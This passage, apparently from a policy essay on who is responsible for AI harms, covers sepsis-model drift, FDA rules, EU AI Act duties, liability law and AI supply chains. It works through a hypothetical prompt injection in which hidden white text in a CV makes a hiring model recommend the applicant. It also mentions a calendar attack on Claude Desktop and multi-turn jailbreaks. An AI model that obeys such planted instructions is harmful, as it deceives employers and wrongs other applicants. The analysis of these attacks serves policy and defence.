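In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

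| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. At Michigan its specificity was 83%, the same as version 1's in 2021, but it detected 60% of cases instead of 33%. The two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis, so the comparison is rough.

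The thresholds are the best argument for local testing. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the model would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases, and users could not have seen this on the screen.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of cases. The model therefore gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis patients. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without a model.

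False alarms remain common. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The Sepsis-3 definition counts only patients for whom clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the evaluation leaves out sepsis that every clinician missed. The evaluation also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

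Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, nearly three years after its replacement came out.

### April 2020

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the patients at Michigan's hospital changed early in the COVID-19 pandemic and the Epic model began raising spurious alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020.

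They call the cause dataset shift, another name for distribution shift. If x stands for everything the record shows about a patient, then

P(x and sepsis) = P(x) × P(sepsis | x)

and either factor can change. A hospital that starts treating older patients will see a change in P(x), but a given set of symptoms may still mean what it did before. COVID-19 changed the second factor as well, because it altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

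Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have a fever and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 200 feverish COVID-19 patients arrive, six of whom also have bacterial sepsis. The share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 12% (36 of 300). Version 1 was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so it would have kept giving fever the same weight. Version 2 is trained on local records, which fits it to the hospital's past patients, but this wouldn't have helped with a disease that none of those patients had.

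The committee had the authority to switch the model off, and one of the letter's authors chaired it. This was evidently Singh, who had helped to run the 2021 test, since he is the only one of them based at Michigan. The shutdown was temporary. All four sites in the 2026 study, including Michigan, were using version 1 for live alerts until they moved to version 2.

### How a hospital can watch for drift

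The simplest thing to monitor is the number of alerts. Michigan admitted about 120 patients a day during the 2021 test, and the model flagged 18% of them, or about 22. If each patient had the same independent chance of triggering an alert, the standard deviation would be

√(120 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 4.2

and a day with 35 or more flagged patients would be more than three standard deviations above normal. Real admissions vary with weekends and flu seasons, so a hospital would need wider limits, but a surge would show up within days. The count doesn't reveal whether the model has gone wrong or the patients really are sicker. It also says nothing about missed cases, which the hospital can find only by establishing later who had sepsis.

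Finlayson and colleagues recommend watching the inputs as well. A routine update to the records software can unintentionally change the definition of a variable. A merger can bring in rural patients who were not in the data used to build an urban hospital's model, and a change in how insurers pay for sepsis can change how often doctors record it. In a new setting, they advise running the model silently first and comparing its scores with what happens to patients before any clinician sees an alert.

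The model is harder to test once staff can see its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no noticeable change in recorded sepsis rates after version 2 arrived. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

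### What clinicians can see

Finlayson and colleagues write that clinicians are "generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems". Their checklist covers 14 causes of dataset shift and gives front-line clinicians something to flag or keep in mind for each. Some of these tasks suit clinicians, since a doctor will know before any committee does that her ward has a new blood test or a new kind of patient. She is much less likely to notice that a model overestimates risk in winter, because detecting that pattern takes hundreds of cases and she sees a few at a time. Cases the model misses are even harder to notice, because they produce no alert for her to question.

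With seven false alerts for every true one, the greater risk is probably that staff stop responding, rather than that they accept a machine's confident mistakes, as people did in the experiments on wrong advice. Ignoring most of the alerts would be reasonable if staff could tell which ones were false. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse assess flagged patients at the bedside, or discussing them in a team meeting. This can separate true alerts from false ones, but both options take staff time.

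For each cause, the checklist gives clinicians a task and the hospital's governance committee a matching one. Its authors came from medicine, computer science and law, and they worked across those disciplines without difficulty. Their plan assumes that a hospital has such a committee and people who can do the analysis.

### Which hospitals test

Many hospitals do test their predictive models. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a September 2025 brief from the US government's health technology office, reports a national survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 82% had tested at least some of them for accuracy on local data, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after installation. The share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had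 evaluated or monitored all or most of them after installation was 58%.

The averages hide a large difference between hospitals. On what appears to be the same "all or most" measure, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested for accuracy, against 41% of independent ones, and 62% against 38% had monitored their models. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found a similar pattern in the 2023 data, where richer and more technically expert hospitals did more evaluation. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive models at all (37% against 86%), so fewer patients encounter an untested model than these percentages might suggest.

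The survey may overstate local testing. The hospitals reported on themselves, and the question counted any test on data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital could answer yes because another hospital in its system had run the test, even though version 1 performed quite differently across nine hospitals in a single network.

Small hospitals have a statistical problem that hiring an analyst wouldn't solve. One that admits 500 patients a year, 7% of whom develop sepsis, will see 35 cases. If the model catches a third of them, the 95% margin of error is

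1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 35) ≈ 0.16

After keeping careful records for a year, the hospital still couldn't tell whether the model finds one case in six or one in two. It would have to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

Epic is an obvious candidate to do the pooling, because its software holds the scores and the records at each site. Finlayson and colleagues note that vendors commonly provide updated measures of local performance. Epic can't observe local patients the way a doctor can, or know how a particular ward responds to alerts, but with the hospitals' permission it could compare these measures across hundreds of sites and warn those where the model had started to fail. Hospitals depend heavily on suppliers like Epic. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 74% of hospitals using predictive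 AI in 2025 had models from their records vendor.

In the ONC survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and only 3% named no one. ONC likens this to banks, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same financial models. The arrangement works if each group does its own check, but it could produce Thompson's problem of many hands.

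### What the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require evidence from the vendor before a hospital installs a model, but only if the software counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from this category in 2016. To qualify for this exclusion, a program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use ordinary medical information to offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently and not rely primarily on the software.

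A sepsis alarm probably doesn't qualify for the exclusion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test of independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for one. CITI Program, a US provider of research training, lists sepsis alerts among the products the FDA still clearly treats as devices. The exclusion matters more for longer-term predictions. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar data, but it would still oversee the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

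The agency's position has shifted slightly. In January 2025 it defended its 2022 guidance and rejected a petition against it. A year later it loosened some of the same positions, as the National Law Review points out. Time-critical use no longer disqualifies software under the condition about recommendations, but it still does under the condition about independent review. The FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulation.

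The guidance is not binding on the FDA or the companies, and it covers what counts as a device but not how a hospital should test one. In 2021, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that hospitals could easily check and turn off.

For software outside its remit, the FDA recommends that vendors describe their development data so that a clinician can "assess whether the data is representative of their patient population". This leaves the check for distribution shift to the person with the least time and the fewest cases to do it with. The description is still useful because a hospital's analysts can read it too. Epic built version 1 on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A Michigan doctor who knew that in 2019 might have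 asked how closely those patients resembled hers, but she could not have learned from it how COVID-19 would change what a fever meant in April 2020.

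## How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The FDA's guidance leaves open who must test a sepsis model at each hospital. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, was written to settle such questions in advance. It divides duties between the provider of an AI system and the deployer, and most of these duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. That class covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services.

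### The provider's duties

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against thresholds set beforehand. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the article also puts the remedies in order. The provider must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then control whatever remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Telling users to check the output, as OpenAI does in its terms, would not be enough for a high-risk system if a feasible design change would reduce the errors.

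The provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require assessment by an outside body, so the provider of a hiring system certifies its own product.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The article mentions a "stop" button, which Yue needed for her email agent.

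Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness is a modest aim, given how poorly warnings worked in the experiments on wrong advice. A regulator could cite the word "effectively" and ask the provider to show that overseers catch errors, but the article sets no test or minimum catch rate. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" (*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*).

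In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and roughly follows Lin and colleagues' line between safety and security. Robustness means resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to change the system's use, output or performance, for example with inputs designed to cause a mistake. Much of this depends on terms such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", and the technical standards meant to make them precise are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

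Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after the sale, including data from deployers. This monitoring would suit a problem like the drift in Epic's sepsis model.

### The deployer's duties

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when a type of system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

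Deployers can do most of these tasks. An employer, for example, chooses its own staff, sets their workload and can see how they use the tool. But some deployers don't seem to know that the tasks are theirs. A practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act wrote for IAPP that a common misconception about Article 26 is "That is the vendor's job". This is one person's experience with clients, and it concerns companies, not disciplines.

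Legislators have weakened a related duty that covers all AI systems, citing the burden on smaller companies. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent, trained overseers still applies.

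### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Commission proposed this amending law in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS list the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions; AI literacy |
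| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
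| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready. This is fair, because a provider can't easily prove "appropriate" robustness before anyone has defined it. But the delay means Articles 9, 14, 15, 25 and 26 don't yet bind anyone. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

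A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling copies of it after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage large security improvements, since a significant change would trigger all the requirements at once. Products built on language models change often, so many may lose the exemption anyway, depending largely on whether the authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

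### A CV with a hidden instruction

Suppose the high-risk rules are in force and an employer uses a hiring system, built on a language model, to rank 400 applicants. One applicant has hidden a line of white text in his CV telling the model to recommend him, as in David C's example of prompt injection. The system recommends him and 19 others for interview, and a recruiter approves the list.

The system is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but it never exempts tools that profile people. Scoring applicants' suitability for a job is profiling, so the exemption does not apply here.

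The provider must foresee prompt injection through CVs. Reading strangers' CVs is the system's intended purpose, so the provider can't dismiss the attack as an odd misuse. Article 9 covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce, and prompt injection is one of them, even if nobody can eliminate it. The employer has no equivalent duty unless it is a public body or provides public services, in which case it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

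The provider again has the main duty to prevent the attack, under Article 15. The applicant may submit a CV but has no permission to change the ranking, so he seems to fit the article's description of an unauthorised third party altering the output. The provider could convert each CV to an image and have the model read only what a person would see, which would remove hidden white text but not visible instructions. It could also score each CV separately, so that one applicant's text couldn't lower another's score. The Act doesn't specify how many attacks a resilient system may let through. The employer's duty to ensure that input data are relevant and representative applies only as far as it controls the data, and applicants write their own CVs.

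The recruiter is responsible for noticing the hidden text, although she can't see white text on a white page. If she opens five of the 20 recommended CVs at random, she has a 25% chance of opening the one with hidden text, and even then she would have to notice that the summary praises experience the CV doesn't mention. The provider could help her by flagging hidden text, and Article 14's requirement for suitable interface tools is a good argument that it must. The applicant who came 21st, and so lost an interview, will know that the employer used an AI system and may be entitled to an explanation of its role in the decision, but she has no access to anyone else's CV.

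Suppose the recruiter does discover the trick. The employer must report a "serious incident" immediately, and the provider must then report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One undeserved interview is probably none of these. The employer would still have to pass on monitoring information to the provider, but only "where relevant", so it could reject the applicant and tell nobody. A provider with 500 customers could then miss a pattern that each of them sees only once.

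This division of duties makes sense for foreseeing and preventing the attack, since the provider has both the duty and the means. But a responsibility gap could open if the provider builds no tool for finding hidden text, because the recruiter would then have to notice the attack without one.

### Suppliers and changed purposes

The provider of the hiring system may not have built the language model inside it. *Article 25* requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The article has explicitly named AI models since July 2026. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

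Such agreements are harder to make for AI agents. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses job applications. It may combine several models and call outside web services, so the provider may be unable to identify every supplier, and the operator of a search service may not know that a hiring system is using it. Schnurr proposes that each company should deal only with its direct suppliers, who would get what they need from their own. This is practical, but Article 25 contains little about suppliers further up the chain, and information can get lost on the way. If a relevant warning has to pass through three companies and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the provider only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Schnurr would also confine the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the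 high-risk system. That limit would benefit large suppliers, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared.

Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants would probably be changing its purpose in this way, and would take on the provider's duties for a system it didn't build and can't inspect.

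The July 2026 amendment helps such a company somewhat by requiring the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, allow access for testing and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is arguably reasonable, because the maker of a general chatbot can't prepare for every use, and an employer that sees a clear prohibition knows to buy something else. But one sentence in the terms of use can leave the employer with all the duties and no right to the information it needs to perform them.

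### Email agents and companion chatbots

Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine which use applies to a system. A general email agent sold for managing mail has no listed use, so it isn't high-risk under Annex III even if it can do a lot of damage, such as deleting a mailbox or sending money.

If Yue's accident had happened in the EU, the Act would have done little about it. Someone who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer under the Act, so nobody would have had a deployer's duties. OpenClaw is open-source, and most of the Act does not apply to open-source software unless it is high-risk, used for a prohibited practice or subject to the transparency rules. The developer of the underlying model would still have had duties, but none that required OpenClaw to have a working stop button.

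Companion chatbots are also missing from Annex III. The annex lists emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data. A chatbot that detects despair in typed messages would therefore not qualify, though one that analyses a user's voice might. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be high-risk as a medical device.

For other companion chatbots, the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. The provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty does little for a user who already knows that and depends on the chatbot anyway.

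Two prohibitions come closer to that problem, one on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and the other on exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation. Both apply only when a system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They might apply to an AI companion designed to make lonely teenagers feel guilty about logging off, but are harder to apply to safeguards that weaken by accident in a long conversation, because it is unclear whether a system "exploits" a vulnerability that its developer was trying to protect.

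The model's developer must also document the model's testing and inform companies that build on it. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks as well, including serious effects on public health. Failing safeguards in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could be such a risk, but the developer is the first to assess whether they are.

### Responsibility for risks that users can't see

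*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption behind many of these arrangements that a regulated organisation knows the risks of its activity and can control them. The paper studies the AI Act along with the rules for data protection, online platforms and UK financial services, and argues that this assumption often fails for an organisation that uses an AI agent (the "user" in the paper and the "deployer" in the Act). Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when several suppliers' reasonable choices interact.

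Contracts are of limited help. A bank can ask its supplier for information only if it knows what to ask for. The developer can document biases in its training data, but it probably can't predict how the resulting risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulation aimed only at users makes them liable for risks they can neither understand nor control.

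Reed and colleagues still want the user to be primarily responsible, and there are good reasons for this. The user decides to hand a task to an AI system, knows most about the task, and can set technical limits on what the system may do. They describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. If it had succeeded, an organisation could have escaped its duties by automating decisions with a system it didn't understand. The person harmed also usually knows which employer or agency made the decision, but not who supplied the model.

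A practical objection to assigning responsibility is that it can penalise organisations that look for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that an organisation that monitors closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors minimally can plausibly claim ignorance. For example, an employer that searched last year's CVs for hidden text might find that it had interviewed a dozen cheats and passed over a dozen better applicants. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring monitoring and logs, but the employer still has some choice about how hard to look.

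It seems possible to accept most of both arguments. The employer can be responsible for its decision to use a hiring system and for how its staff use it, while the supplier is responsible for the design and for disclosing what it knows. The AI Act already comes close to this for high-risk systems. Reed and colleagues mainly criticise its detailed procedures, which they say can turn compliance into box-ticking, rather than this division of responsibility. Deployers of email agents and chatbots that are not classed as high-risk have much less right to information from upstream suppliers.

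Regulators can also give users more bargaining power without regulating suppliers directly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to obtain certain promises from the companies that run their IT, including that they will disclose problems and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering these firms special terms that a single firm would have struggled to negotiate. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the work of Reed and colleagues. Their proposal to regulate suppliers seems to go against Microsoft's commercial interest, though keeping customers primarily responsible does not.

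### Compensation after harm

Authorities enforce the AI Act, mostly through orders and fines. The Act gives an injured person no right to damages. Those claims fall under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the person shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data not used for professional purposes.

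These rules could help a home user who loses family photographs in an attack like the one on Claude Desktop. A court can't reduce the manufacturer's liability merely because an attacker also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer could argue that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. It could also blame the user for switching off the confirmation prompts, since a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault. It couldn't easily use the directive's defence for defects that science was unable to discover, because prompt injection is already well known.

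Claims against chatbots face another difficulty. The directive covers psychological harm, but its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A company could argue that a harmful answer is information, like bad advice in a book, and the claimant would reply that the software that produced it was defective. The EU's courts have not yet settled this for chatbots.

The applicant who came 21st can't use the directive, because a lost interview is a purely economic loss. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped her. It covered fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. She now has only national law, under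 which she would generally have to prove that the provider or the employer was at fault. She would first have to learn about the white text in another applicant's CV.

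## What the cases share and where they differ

The EU's lawmakers tried to settle in advance who must do what about an AI system. In the other six cases, people mostly argued about it after something had gone wrong. The table compares all seven.

| Case | Who named the hazard | Who had to deal with it | Could they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry and Claude Desktop | Security specialists | Users, through their choice of tools and permissions | Partly; they could insist on confirming commands, but not see where a command came from |
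| Email agent | OpenClaw's documentation described compaction; ML researchers later measured the losses | The user | Partly, if she knew about compaction |
| Chatbot | OpenAI, publicly in August 2025 | Users, parents and crisis services, then increasingly OpenAI | OpenAI could; a teenager in crisis mostly couldn't |
| Invented citations | Courts, from 2023 | Whoever files the document | Lawyers could; many people without lawyers couldn't |
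| Test car | Human factors researchers, by the 1990s | A lone operator | Probably in this crash, but not reliably over months of uneventful driving |
| Sepsis model | Clinical researchers | Each hospital and its clinicians | Large hospitals could; small ones had too few patients |
| EU AI Act | Legislators | Providers and deployers | Providers mostly; deployers only with information from suppliers |

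Everyone in the third column could do something, but in each case a company further up the chain, or in OpenClaw's case its maintainers, could have done more, or done it for more people at once. For example, Epic could compare its model's results across hundreds of hospitals. A strict responsibility gap, in which no party has both the duty and the means, therefore describes only some of these hazards. It fits the small hospital and the person who goes to court without a lawyer much better than the law firm.

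### Duties without means

A recruiter can't see white text on a white page, and a hospital with 35 sepsis cases a year can't measure a model's accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews a system's decisions but can't in practice judge them independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or authority. Their article is a perspective piece that draws on other people's research, so it doesn't estimate how common this is.

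Institutions can also take away means that a person already has. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes NarxCare, a program that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind it says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can obtain its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients in pain go without medicine they need. These doctors have the skill and formal authority to overrule the software, but they risk their careers if they do so.

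### Components and the people who build them

In the calendar attack, each tool worked as described. At Uber, instructors trained operators to watch for pedestrians whose crossing the software wasn't designed to predict. Interviews with engineers help explain why hazards that arise from a combination of parts get so little attention.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022, revised 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought somebody elsewhere in the chain should prevent it. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can use a part without knowing how it works. Modularity makes large systems possible, but, as they explain in a summary for the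 Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it also splits up the knowledge that someone would need in order to feel responsible.

One interviewee had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was part of an open-source project. He also didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations, because the next engineer would know about bias. He placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. Another interviewee, further up the supply chain, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users for him.

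Concern for reputation sometimes made practitioners look further. The translation engineer was uneasy about his employer's logo appearing on a biased product, and the technical lead said his company vetted its customers.

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. The interviews also record what engineers believed, not what happened to a particular hazard. They are still the most direct evidence that people who know about a kind of harm expect others to prevent it. However, those others were mainly clients and other engineers, so the interviews are better evidence of a gap along the supply chain than of one between disciplines. The technical lead is a partial exception, since he left a problem to colleagues in the same company who did a different kind of work.

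### Hazards that take time to appear

The email agent, the chatbot, the test car and the sepsis model all became more hazardous with use. A short test before release would have missed this unless it simulated a full mailbox, a long conversation, months of monotonous driving or an epidemic.

People's trust also changes with use. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result "calibration debt":

calibration debt = actual reliance − reliance that the system's performance warrants

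They illustrate it with a schematic graph and don't measure it, but simple arithmetic shows how it could build up. Suppose a system fails badly once in 1,000 uses, independently each time. After 200 uses, about 82% of users (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82) would never have seen a failure, and it would be natural for them to check less. A company with 10,000 such users would have around 2,000 failures in its logs. That is enough to estimate the failure rate, which individual users couldn't do from their own experience, provided the company can recognise the failures.

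Researchers who study attacks already knew that long conversations could weaken a model's safeguards. Kasneci and Kasneci cite work from 2024 in which testers broke models' safeguards by spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. OpenAI's older self-harm test used short requests, so the company's adversarial testers may have known something that would have helped the test's designers. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody outside the company knows what the two groups told each other, and a user in distress behaves differently from an attacker.

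Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the failures people miss look plausible, arise across several components, build up over time and weaken the means of correcting them. Invented citations fit this description well. They look genuine, they reach a court only when a lawyer fails to check the model's work, and better models may lead lawyers to check less. Kasneci and Kasneci call such failures "hidden", a word that suits some of the other cases less well. Yue noticed almost at once that her emails were disappearing, and psychologists had published experiments on automation complacency 25 years before the crash in Tempe. The general hazard was usually public knowledge, even though individual errors were often hard to spot in time.

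### What each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that modern AI products make responsibility harder to assign than older software did. Companies used to buy components and build them into their products, but now they often rent them. The AI model runs on the supplier's computers and stays under the supplier's control, while data passes back and forth between the two companies. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that belong to others. A company may know little about businesses only one or two steps away in the supply chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". They argue from existing research and examples and present no new data.

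System prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a language model, are one example. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but can see only what it added. The supplier of a hiring tool might instruct the model to keep summaries under 50 words, while an employer instructs it to mention anything odd about a CV. Each instruction is sensible, but together they could cause the model to leave out the one oddity that mattered, and neither company could find the reason by reading its own prompt.

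Even researchers have difficulty finding out who depends on whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search public documents from November 2022 onwards and extract the relationships they described. The system collected more than 13,000 documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents leave out private deals. Such a map can show that two companies work together, but an employer would usually need more detail to learn which model reads its applicants' CVs.

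Limited visibility is a good explanation for the difficulties deployers face under the EU AI Act. It doesn't explain the calendar attack, because Claude Desktop handles the calls to both tools. It also doesn't explain the chatbot case, because OpenAI built the model, ran the product and stored the conversations.

### Who pays for prevention

Cobbe and colleagues also argue that AI providers arrange their supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while limiting their own legal risk. Smaller customers, for example, usually have to accept a standard contract. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a stakeholder analysis, adds that a party's power affects its chance of a remedy. A large corporate customer can put pressure on a model's developer, while individual consumers have influence mainly in large numbers.

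A hazard can persist for this reason even when everybody agrees about who should fix it. Let c be the cost of a safeguard to the company, b the loss that the company itself would avoid by adding it, and B the loss that everyone together would avoid. If

b < c < B

then the safeguard is worth having, but the company saves money by leaving it out. Suppose an extra confirmation step would cost a software company $2 million a year in lost custom and prevent $10 million of harm, of which only $1 million would fall on the company. It would lose $1 million a year by adding the step, and society as a whole would lose $8 million if it didn't.

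The evidence that companies reasoned like this is uneven. Uber's switch from two employees per car to one let it run more cars, which is a clear commercial benefit. The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o to beat a competitor. Anthropic explained its reply to LayerX by pointing to users' choices, and nothing public shows a commercial motive. OpenClaw is free, so a wish to protect sales probably doesn't explain its weak stop control.

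### A framework of unaccountability

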